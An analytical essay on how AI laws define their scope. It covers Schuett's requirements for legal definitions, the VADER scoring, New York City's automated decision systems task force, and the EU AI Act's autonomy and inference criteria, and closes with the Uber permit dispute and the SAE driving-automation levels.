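# Defining an AI law's scope by contested properties: autonomy, general purpose and consciousness

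## What a scope clause does and how to test a proposed trigger

A scope clause sets which systems, models, uses or companies a law covers. The law's other provisions, such as duties to test a product, keep records or report accidents, bind only those the clause covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes four parts: what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect. The first part, which lawyers call the material scope, is particularly hard to draft for AI because people use "artificial intelligence" for programs that play games, write text, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye disease, and the risks of those programs have little in common.

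A trigger is the property or event that brings something under a law, or under a stricter tier of it. Some triggers, such as a company's annual revenue, are easy to apply. Others, such as autonomy, generality of purpose and consciousness, are contested properties, meaning that experts dispute what the property is or whether a given system has it.

A trigger can be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's purpose does not call for, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it does. For example, a law confined to modern machine learning would have missed the algorithm that UK regulators introduced in 2020, after the pandemic had led to the cancellation of school exams, to derive pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. As O'Shaughnessy (2022) points out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, the method was decades-old statistics, yet it raised the same worries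 about bias and transparency as the most complex systems do, and senior civil servants resigned over it.

Legislators can seldom write the harm itself into a scope clause, because the harm appears only after the product is in use. Instead they use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the harm, as a lorry's weight stands in for the damage it does to a road. The best-known proxy in AI law is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute stands in for what a model can do, which in turn stands in for how dangerous it might be, so the proxy can fail at either step.

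### Who applies the clause

The company building a product is the first to decide whether the law covers it, usually before any official has heard of the product. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* set out two steps under the EU AI Act. The first is to determine whether the product is an AI system, and the second is to identify its intended purpose, as specified by the provider (broadly, the company that puts it on the market). Under the Act's *Article 6 classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, a provider that considers a system on the list of high-risk uses not to be high-risk must document that assessment before marketing the system and give the document to a national authority on request. This duty does not apply to a provider that has concluded its product is not an AI system.

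Companies apply a scope clause first, then a regulator, and finally a court if anyone sues. Companies make many errors, most of which go unnoticed and uncorrected. One that wants to save money will read a doubtful clause narrowly, while a cautious one may comply with rules the legislature never intended for it. A regulator can correct only the cases it finds, and the size of its staff limits how many it can examine. A court sees very few cases, often years late, but its reading of a word can bind everyone who applies the law afterwards. A trigger that a judge could apply sensibly after a month of expert evidence may therefore still be a bad one, because most of the people who apply it will have only an afternoon to decide and a stake in the result.

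Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, notes that the scope and meaning of statutory definitions are often litigated in US federal courts, and that a poorly constructed definition can lead a court to invalidate the statute. Richardson also reports that most US state drafting manuals offer only generic advice about definitions and some offer none, with Delaware's the one exception.

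### The layers of the main laws

The EU AI Act uses several triggers. The first is the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1), which includes some degree of autonomy as one element. The Act applies only to AI solutions that meet this definition (European Commission, 2025), and it then regulates them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. A separate branch covers general-purpose AI models, which have significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks, with a stricter tier for those that pose "systemic risk". According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model enters that tier through a rebuttable presumption. The law presumes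 high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), but the provider may contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, summarizes the design as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when the two sets of high-risk rules begin to apply.

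The laws of California, New York and Illinois start with a numerical threshold instead. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define the material scope of a law. In his view, a law should rest its scope on a term only if the term can be defined in a way that meets six requirements for legal definitions, which he draws from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. He argues that no existing definition of AI meets the most important of these requirements, and he doubts that any could.

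| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from | Do existing definitions of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No |
| No under-inclusion | The definition takes in all cases that do | Effectiveness | No |
| Precision | One can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine | No |
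| Understandability | People without expert knowledge can in principle apply it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicability | One can decide a case with little effort, from information typically available | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexibility | It accommodates technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes |

Schuett calls his grades in the last column subjective, but he gives concrete reasons for them. Definitions based on the pursuit of goals cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation. They may also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals, even though regulators should worry about exactly that kind of car. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence depend on what human intelligence is, which is itself disputed. The Turing test, which a machine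 passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, would be unworkable because a court cannot run one each time it has to decide whether a statute applies.

Schuett gives two reasons why the vagueness of "AI" is a problem even though courts cope with many other imprecise words in statutes. First, vagueness comes in degrees, and "AI" is near the extreme. Second, leaving the word to judges only passes the problem to them, because they will have to develop distinctions that meet the same six requirements. The second reason seems to me weaker than the first in only one respect, which Schuett concedes. Lawyers in common-law countries are used to definitions that courts build case by case, and some think courts do it better.

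A harder objection is that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did use a single definition of AI. In the 2021 revision of the paper, Schuett replied that this definition was an "empty shell" because the scope was really set by two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses. That reply is now only partly right. The Act as adopted dropped the list of techniques, and the rules on AI systems don't apply to a product that falls outside the general definition in Article 3(1). The reply still holds for the high-risk tier, where the list of uses largely determines which systems are covered.

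Schuett instead proposes starting with the risk that the law is meant to reduce and defining that risk's main causes, which may be technical approaches (how developers made the system), applications (what people use it for) or capabilities (what it can do). None of these is sufficient alone. For example, the capability to manipulate physical objects covers both industrial robots and vending machines, though only the robots are much of a danger. By Schuett's own grading, all three still miss cases, and only applications avoid over-inclusion; they improve on the term "AI" mostly by being more precise and easier to use. He therefore recommends combining them, as in a law on facial recognition (application) for law enforcement using supervised learning (technical approach).

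### Vague terms and contested terms

A New York City task force had to work with a legal definition that its members could not agree on. In August 2017 a council member, James Vacca, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. After negotiations the council dropped the disclosure duties and passed a law that only created the task force, which had 18 months to recommend how the city should oversee its "automated decision systems". The law defined these as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make decisions or help make them.

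The task force convened in the summer of 2018 and made the definition an early priority. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical account by researchers and advocates, reports that the task force spent its meetings that autumn and winter mainly on this question. In April 2019 the chairs told the council that they still had no consensus and that the task force had not reviewed any system in use in the city. The city did not plan to give them a list of these systems. Members were therefore debating a definition without cases to test it on.

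The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) used the example of a spreadsheet to explain the difficulty. On a literal reading, an employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula is using an automated decision system, and so is an agency with a sophisticated predictive model. Some members wanted to keep this breadth because they feared excluding something relevant. Others thought it would draw attention away from the tools the law was about and make the recommendations infeasible. After many months the members had not agreed on an alternative, and they turned to criteria for deciding which systems deserve attention first, such as the use of personal information, how easily someone can explain the tool, and the size and duration of its effects on people.

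The task force's report contains eight main recommendations, including a central body to guide agencies and a process for assessing whether a system disproportionately harms protected groups. O'Shaughnessy therefore goes too far in writing that the task force's ambitions had by then narrowed to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. The recommendations are rather general, though, and the members acknowledged that they had sometimes given up specifics to reach consensus.

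The task force disagreed over spreadsheets because the term it was defining was contested, not merely vague. People hesitate over the borderline cases of a vague term such as "tall", but they agree that a person of two metres is tall and that one of a metre and a half is not. With a contested term, they disagree about the clear cases too. Everyone on the task force knew what a spreadsheet is, so more facts about spreadsheets would not have settled the matter. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a non-government member who argued that spreadsheets could qualify depending on the context and purpose of their use. Other members thought that including spreadsheets showed the definition was too broad.

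Vague terms and contested terms need different remedies. A legislature can fix a vague term by choosing a number or listing examples, though this will treat cases near the line somewhat arbitrarily. A number doesn't help with a contested term until people agree on what to count, so the legislature has to choose one meaning openly or use a different property.

### Scoring definitions

*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to judge definitions. VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation" and has seven premises. A definition should avoid technologies that may become obsolete, treat market sectors alike, use unambiguous technical terms, use objective technical terms, exclude work outside computing, exclude computing that is not AI, and include all AI techniques. The paper tests the last three premises with examples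 of what a definition should cover and what it should leave out. A definition that fails to treat sectors alike or to make either exclusion is rated "critical risk". Any other failure means "revision needed", and a definition with no failures is "appropriate for regulation".

Bezerra and colleagues scored seven definitions, two from the OECD (the intergovernmental organisation whose wording many legislators have copied) and five from proposals or orders in the United States, the EU, the UK and Brazil. They found none appropriate for regulation. Both OECD definitions are broad enough to cover a thermostat and the governor of a steam engine. The paper's conclusion puts five of the seven at critical risk, but its case-by-case discussion adds a sixth, the EU's 2021 proposal. The researchers did not score the EU's AI Act as adopted, but its definition closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, which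 they rated at critical risk.

A VADER score measures how well a definition matches what computer scientists call AI, not how well it matches the harm. Bezerra and colleagues recommend that a definition list techniques that only AI systems use. The British grading algorithm, which used old-fashioned statistics, would probably fall outside such a list, and the definition would score better for excluding it. That is the wrong result for a law meant to protect pupils or job applicants. VADER is more useful as a check on drafting, because a drafter who uses it has to test whether the definition covers a thermostat before a company's lawyers raise the question.

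### Five questions for a trigger

The requirements and failures above come down to five questions that one can put to any proposed trigger.

1. **Does the property track the harm?** This takes in both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. A property can be perfectly clear and still have little to do with the danger.
2. **Can an outsider verify it?** A regulator needs records, tests or other evidence that do not depend on the company's word, and the company itself needs to be able to find the answer at reasonable cost.
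3. **Do experts agree on cases?** One can try this out before enactment by giving the same twenty systems to several experts separately and comparing their lists.
4. **Can a developer remove it cheaply while the harm remains?** If so, the trigger invites avoidance, which is lawful redesign or relabelling that escapes a rule without reducing the harm it targets.
5. **Can the authorities update it?** The OECD's 2019 definition spoke of predictions, recommendations and decisions, and so arguably left out systems that generate text and images; the EU's draft had to add the word "content". Under the AI Act the European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year.

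Four of these questions restate Schuett's list in fewer words. The exception is the fourth, which has no counterpart there or among the premises of VADER, because both test a definition against a fixed set of systems. But companies read statutes, and the set of systems changes once the law is in force. The questions can also conflict, because the properties that are easiest to verify are often loose proxies for harm.

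### Weighing the two errors

To illustrate the first question, suppose a market has 1,000 AI systems, 50 of which are hazardous. A legislature is considering three triggers.

| Trigger | Systems covered | Hazardous systems covered | Share of all hazards caught | Share of covered systems that are hazardous | Hazards missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 45 | 90% | 7.5% | 5 | 555 |
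| B | 120 | 40 | 80% | 33.3% | 10 | 80 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 45 | 5 |

Trigger A catches the most hazardous systems, while C has the highest proportion of hazardous systems among those it covers, so the choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *m* be the cost of missing one hazardous system and *c* the cost of covering one harmless system. The total cost of errors is then 5*m* + 555*c* under A, 10*m* + 80*c* under B and 45*m* + 5*c* under C. C is cheapest when *m* is less than about 2.1 times *c*, B is cheapest from there up to 95 times *c*, and A is cheapest above that. If compliance costs €10,000 for each harmless system, A is cheaper than B only if missing a hazardous system costs more than €950,000.

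A further option is to cover all 1,000 systems, which costs 950*c* and misses no hazards. Going from B to A adds 480 systems and catches 5 more hazards, or one per 96 systems added. Going from A to everything adds 400 systems and catches the last 5, or one per 80. So if the first step is worth taking, the second is too, and A is never the cheapest of the four options. A broad trigger can therefore be a poor choice even if it looks moderate because it leaves out many systems.

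No real legislature has such a table, because nobody knows in advance which 50 systems are hazardous, and both costs are guesses. But the drafter partly controls *c*, because it depends on the duties the law imposes on covered systems. A wide trigger is reasonable if the law requires only an entry in a register, since *c* is then small, but the same trigger may be indefensible if the law requires a licence or an outside audit. This is one reason to build a law in layers, with light duties on many systems and heavy ones on few.

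The figures also assume that developers don't change their systems to avoid the trigger. Suppose the developers of 20 of the 40 hazardous systems covered by B find a cheap change that takes them outside the trigger without reducing the hazard. B now covers 100 systems, of which 20 are hazardous. It catches 40% of the hazardous systems instead of 80%, and the developers of the 80 harmless systems still have to comply.

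## Autonomy in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes autonomy, but this criterion excludes almost nothing from the law. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input "how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Recital 12, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, explains several of these terms. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own.

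The word "autonomy" entered Article 3(1) late, in a dispute that was mostly about programming techniques. In doubtful cases the verb "infers" usually decides.

### From a list of techniques to a general formula

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined AI by how developers had made it. Software was an AI system if it used at least one technique from an annex and generated outputs for objectives humans had defined. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) lists the annex's three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as programs that apply rules written by experts; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The proposal would have let the Commission amend this list without new legislation. Autonomy appeared only in a recital, as something AI systems could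 have to varying degrees.

The third group covers much ordinary software. Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) called the requirement about outputs and objectives "almost meaningless", because it would seemingly exclude only software that had no output or no human designer. Only the annex could therefore narrow the definition. Barczentewicz (2022) wrote in *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed* that the draft would cover "virtually all software". Ireland made a similar complaint in the governments' comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). It feared a disproportionate burden on ordinary automated processes and wanted the definition to treat trained models as fundamental to AI. ITIF's *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral* (2023) was concerned with machine-learning systems whose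 workings people cannot interpret, and proposed confining the law to technologies with novel risks.

Civil-society groups wanted a broad definition because simple programs already made decisions about people. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, noted that public authorities used them to manage welfare payments and companies used them to score creditworthiness. It asked legislators to include every system that might affect fundamental rights. The two members who led the work in Parliament also wanted a broad definition. According to a press release from the European Parliament (2022), they saw no need to exclude any AI system in advance because the duties would apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and some systems that need transparency. In an opinion from the European Parliament (2022), the industry committee's rapporteur asked for an internationally recognised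 definition.

In a March 2022 *Wired* essay, summarised in Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, ethics and technology professor Joanna Bryson objected to limiting the definition to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people ordinarily consider intelligent, because this could leave systems without oversight. Bryson also warned that a bad definition might push companies and governments towards "the second-best system. Or third." The school's summary applies this warning to definitions that are too broad, although people often cite it against narrow ones. The summary adds that Bryson favoured a simple, broad definition.

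A firm has a reason to switch to a worse tool only if the law burdens the better tool but not the worse one. If a lender must document a trained model but not a set of handwritten rules, it may choose the handwritten rules even when they misjudge more applicants. A definition that covered every way of doing the task with software would remove that reason, although some firms might then stop using software for it.

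The governments in the Council of the EU chose a narrower text. One of their 2022 drafts required "a certain level" of autonomy, which they changed to "elements" of autonomy for clarity and precision. Neither phrase specifies how much autonomy is enough. The agreed position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from "more classical software systems", and deleted the annex. It also required the system to infer how to achieve its objectives, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022).

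The European Parliament (2023) removed techniques from the article and moved "varying levels of autonomy" into it. Parliament's version did not require inference, so its scope depended almost entirely on what autonomy meant. One recital distinguished AI from simpler software by its capabilities for learning, reasoning or modelling. According to another, comparatively simple techniques, such as decision trees, could also leave legal gaps.

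Parliament's text also replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", the wording in the final Act. This closed a gap that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had found. ICCL's *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?* gives the example of a self-driving car. A person chooses the destination, but the car's software sets further objectives on the way, such as avoiding a collision. Read literally, the 2021 definition could have excluded a system from the law because it was more autonomous.

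| Text | Autonomy | Inference | Techniques | Power to update them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Only in a recital | Not required | Three groups in an annex | Commission could amend the annex |
| Council position, 2022 | "Elements of autonomy" | Required | Two groups in the article | Commission could specify techniques within the groups |
| Parliament position, 2023 | "Varying levels of autonomy" | Not required | None in the article | None |
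| Final Act, 2024 | "Varying levels of autonomy" | Required | None in the article; two groups in recital 12 | None; the Commission issues guidelines |

The final text combines Parliament's phrase on autonomy with the Council's verb. It otherwise closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition, but the OECD notes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy, which describes AI systems without setting a condition for being one. The EU put the phrase inside the definition, where lawyers have to treat it as a requirement. Following the OECD has a clear appeal, since laws elsewhere also borrow their definitions. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) finds that nearly all legal definitions of AI come from four families, including the OECD's. Following the OECD did not satisfy those who wanted a narrow law, and Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part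 I* (2024) still called the result "very broad".

### Why autonomy excludes so little

The main official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February 2025, with a July version referenced as C(2025) 5053. It divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, five of which exclude almost no software and are met even by a payroll program. "Machine-based" covers any computation, even on quantum or biological hardware. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Objectives can be implicit and deduced from the system's behaviour. The list of outputs is open-ended, and the environment they influence can be a flow of data.

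Recital 12 of the Act explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission concludes that this excludes systems designed to run "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". A system that needs a person to type in every input still has enough autonomy, as long as it generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or "explicitly and exactly specified". So does a program that applies experts' rules to a person's answers and produces a recommendation. At one point the Commission refers to a "reasonable" degree of independence, but it does not explain what "reasonable" adds.

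Even a pocket calculator meets this requirement, because when someone types 7 × 8 it returns 56 without anybody controlling the steps. If the calculator is not autonomous because the rules of multiplication specify the answer exactly, then autonomy depends on whether people wrote the rule that produces the output, which is close to the test for inference. The Commission calls the capacity to infer "key to bring about" autonomy. If every system that infers is autonomous for that reason, the autonomy element never excludes a system that meets the inference element.

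The definition sets only a low threshold for autonomy, although it refers to "varying levels". An email filter and a system that runs a warehouse overnight both meet it, and the definition treats them the same. The level of autonomy matters only after a system meets the definition, for example when a provider designs human oversight for a particular use. The threshold is also not a good proxy for harm, because a family can lose its benefits through an automatic refusal or through a score that an official approves without reading.

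### What counts as inference

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new input. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include the building phase, in which developers use a technique that lets the system derive a model from data or draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. A system need not show every element of the definition throughout its life, so a model that stops learning before its release is still an AI system.

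Recital 12 names two groups of such techniques. The first is machine learning, and the Commission's examples include a spam filter trained on labelled emails and language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The second is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as early programs for medical diagnosis that applied rules taken from doctors. For this second group, the Commission's non-binding document repeats the 2021 annex's list almost word for word, though legislators had removed that list from the law. It adds search and optimisation methods, which the annex had grouped with statistics.

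Recital 12 also excludes "simpler traditional software" and systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The Commission derives four classes of excluded systems from this recital. It accepts that some of these systems can infer, but only with "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output".

| Excluded class | Examples | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | Models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth | They improve computation without going beyond "basic data processing" |
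| Basic data processing | Database searches, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed human instructions, or only describe data |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead with handwritten rules | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule can match their performance |

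The exclusion of basic data processing follows fairly directly from the recital. The other exclusions are harder to derive from it, particularly when the excluded system uses machine learning.

### The Irish objections and the best defence

ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) raised three objections to the February version, and the passages it criticised remain in the July text. The first objection concerns logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Commission gives it as an example under mathematical optimisation, and a hurried reader could conclude that the Act excludes every logistic regression. ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only in that context. A regression that helps decide who is eligible for public assistance adjusts a model for making decisions, and the Commission's own distinction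 keeps such models inside the definition.

ICCL's second objection is that the guidelines contradict recital 12. Under the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling, and ICCL thinks any one of these is enough. Yet the Commission writes that the excluded optimisation models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The recital seems to rule that out, and guidelines cannot create an exception that the law lacks.

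The third objection is to the Commission's reasons for excluding systems. The Commission says that long use of a system may indicate basic data processing, and that low performance can take a machine-learning system out of the definition. ICCL calls the first reason "bizarre", and both are poor tests of whether the law should cover a system. The British grading algorithm set students' results using statistical methods that were decades old. A credit model that predicts no better than a simple average is no safer than an accurate one, because it is a worse basis for refusing a loan.

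The guidelines are still defensible. No natural break separates an average, a regression and a neural network, but recital 12 requires the European Commission to find one. The Commission's examples of excluded machine learning mostly concern clouds, satellites and forecasts, where the definition has little effect on anyone's rights. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, rejects exhaustive lists, and notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. It adds that the vast majority of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act, so a company that wrongly classifies its product as an AI system usually loses little.

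That last argument addresses only over-inclusion. Under-inclusion remains a problem because a lender that wrongly decides its credit model is not an AI system will not apply the high-risk rules to it. The Commission could have removed much of this risk by stating that the exclusions for optimisation and simple prediction do not apply to systems that evaluate people.

### Four cases

**A spreadsheet formula.** A benefits office ranks applicants with a spreadsheet formula whose weights its staff chose. The spreadsheet arguably passes the autonomy element, because a clerk enters the data and the program produces a ranking that nobody worked out by hand. It fails the inference element, because people wrote the whole rule and the guidelines classify standard spreadsheet software without AI features as basic data processing. The Act thus settles the case that divided New York's task force, but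 a crude formula can deny someone a benefit without being subject to the Act, as AlgorithmWatch feared.

Suppose a lender's credit score uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of default as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 4*d* + *m*, *d* is the applicant's debt divided by annual income, and *m* is the number of missed payments. An applicant with *d* = 0.5 and one missed payment has z = 0 and a default probability of 50%. Without the missed payment, z is −1 and the probability is about 27%. A program, not the lender's staff, chose the numbers −3, 4 and 1 by finding the values that best fit past loans. This is supervised learning, so the score meets the wording of Article 3(1) and recital 12. The lender's lawyers can cite the guidelines' remarks on regression, long use and basic statistical rules to argue otherwise, but ICCL's reading is better.

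Now suppose a loan officer had picked the same three numbers from experience. The two programs would be identical and would refuse the same people, but the officer's version looks like a rule defined solely by a person, which the definition excludes. It might still qualify as encoded expert knowledge, like the old diagnostic programs. An inspector who saw only the running code could not tell which version it was and would need the lender's development records.

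A traditional chess engine uses minimax search. It works through possible moves and replies, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that programmers wrote. The guidelines exclude it as a classical heuristic, even though they list search methods and expert knowledge among the techniques that enable inference. An engine that learned to score positions from millions of games falls within the definition. The distinction makes no practical difference in chess, which is not a high-risk use, but it would matter for a program that used the same kind of search to assign shifts to workers.

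A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email or a web browser. An agent that asks its user to approve each action is still clearly an AI system under the Act. Its model learned from data, which meets the inference element, and it proposes steps that the user did not specify, which is enough for autonomy. A recommendation is an output whether or not anyone follows it, so requiring human approval does not by itself take a system outside the definition.

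### How practitioners classify their systems

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) reports a study of 78 employees at a company with more than 100,000 staff. The employees classified AI systems under the Act using a web tool that turned the law into a sequence of questions. One question was whether the system generates outputs from input, makes decisions "with some autonomy" and infers responses instead of following only fixed rules.

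The researchers watched the first 11 participants, each of whom classified a real project, such as a chatbot or software that detects fights in train video. Participants often struggled to tell whether the definition of an AI system covered their product. Ten of the 11 later answered a questionnaire, and half agreed that they felt confident using the tool on their own. The other 67 participants worked unobserved while the tool logged their clicks. Of these, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about other EU product laws and outside assessments, more than named the definition. Participants consulted definitions and examples most. Only about 9% opened an expert's contact details, although participants valued having an expert available.

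Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications, but they did not measure how consistently people classify systems. Participants brought their own cases, so the study cannot show whether two people would classify the same product the same way. The company already regarded the projects in the observed phase as AI, so that phase left out most of the spreadsheets and regressions near the boundary. The data predate the Commission's guidelines, which the researchers think helped somewhat, though they note that "limited capacity" remains undefined. Asking several experts to classify the same borderline systems, once with the guidelines and once without, would show whether the guidelines reduce disagreement.

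### Agents and the 2026 amendment

The Act does not define "agent". Its heavier duties depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, so an agent that sorts job applications falls into the same high-risk category as a simple ranking model that does the same job. A recital in Parliament's 2023 draft mentioned risks from "delegating control to AI systems", but the final law has no separate tier for systems to which people delegate more control.

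Developers use "agent" for anything from a chatbot with a search tool to software that works unattended for days, so leaving the term undefined avoids making the Act's application depend on another contested term. The difficulty is then in identifying a system's intended purpose. A provider can describe the purpose of a hiring tool in a sentence, but a general agent may book travel and screen job candidates on the same day. In a milder form of this problem, Schnitzer and colleagues observed that people whose systems had a broad range of functions often struggled to classify them with confidence.

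Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only one existing definition in Article 3, that of "safety component", and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies. It does not define agents. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

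The legislators responded to complaints about breadth by narrowing the term "safety component" and leaving the definition of an AI system broad. The term helps decide which AI systems are high-risk, and it had also confused the employees in the classification study. The European Union explains in a recital that the old wording was not clear enough for providers and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for convenience or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

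Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real", but one of them does reduce the obligations that come with falling under the definition. The Act used to require all providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, even when the system had no high-risk use. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

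## Autonomy in rules for cars, weapons and automated decisions

Almost any software meets the EU AI Act's autonomy requirement, so companies gain little by arguing about the word, but they can gain a great deal under other laws. A company may need a permit only if its car drives without a human, a treaty may ban only weapons that attack without one, and a job applicant may have extra rights only if no person took part in the decision. In all three fields, the regulated party can argue that the rule doesn't apply because a human is still involved.

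### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Under the state's definition, which Fortune (2016) quotes, a car is autonomous if it has the "capability" of driving itself "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with a person behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had no permit, although twenty other companies did. The DMV's chief counsel threatened legal action unless Uber stopped and applied for one.

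Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied that the cars could not yet drive without someone monitoring them and so were not autonomous under the law. He compared them to Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system, whose owners need no permit.

The phrase "without control or monitoring" in the definition can be read two ways. If it means without either, the car must be able to drive with nobody watching, which Uber's cars could not do. If it means without at least one of the two, a car that steers itself under supervision qualifies, but so does a Tesla on Autopilot. Techdirt's *Uber And California DMV Fight Over Definition Of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) took Uber's side and suggested that the DMV was stretching plain wording after the fact because of the company's reputation. The better argument for the DMV is based on the purpose of the permit. Engineers test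 a car on the road because they do not yet trust it to drive alone, so Uber's reading would require testing permits only for cars that need little testing.

No court ruled on which reading was correct. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars a week after the launch, and Uber withdrew them from the city. In March 2017 the company said it would apply for a permit after all, and meanwhile its employees drove two of the cars manually, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). The DMV won because every car needs a registration, autonomous or not. A regulator that couldn't revoke registrations would have had to go to court over the meaning of "capability".

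### The SAE levels and Tesla

Engineers and regulators now usually describe automated driving with six levels from SAE International, a standards body.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
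| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

The most important legal line is between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 3 the human may stop watching. SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a prototype designed to drive itself is at Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it. California later wrote Levels 3 to 5 into its testing rules and described a test vehicle as one that a human test driver or remote operator supervises continuously. Under these rules, a company in Uber's position can no longer cite its safety driver as proof that the car is not autonomous.

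The weakness of this approach is that it relies mainly on the manufacturer's own account of its intentions. Tesla sells software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that steers, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights on city streets. The company told the DMV that the software is a Level 2 system because the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's customers therefore use it without a testing permit, and the company does not file the collision reports and annual counts of "disengagements" that the DMV requires from permit holders. A disengagement is an occasion when the software gives up control or the test driver takes over. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has separately required manufacturers, including Tesla, to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, though fewer kinds of crash than for higher levels.

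Tesla's classification is correct under the standard, since the driver is responsible and Tesla tells drivers so in its instructions. But the classification is a poor guide to harm, because the reporting rules are lighter for cars that probably have worse human supervision. A permit holder's test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, while a Tesla owner has had no such training and may be driving home from work.

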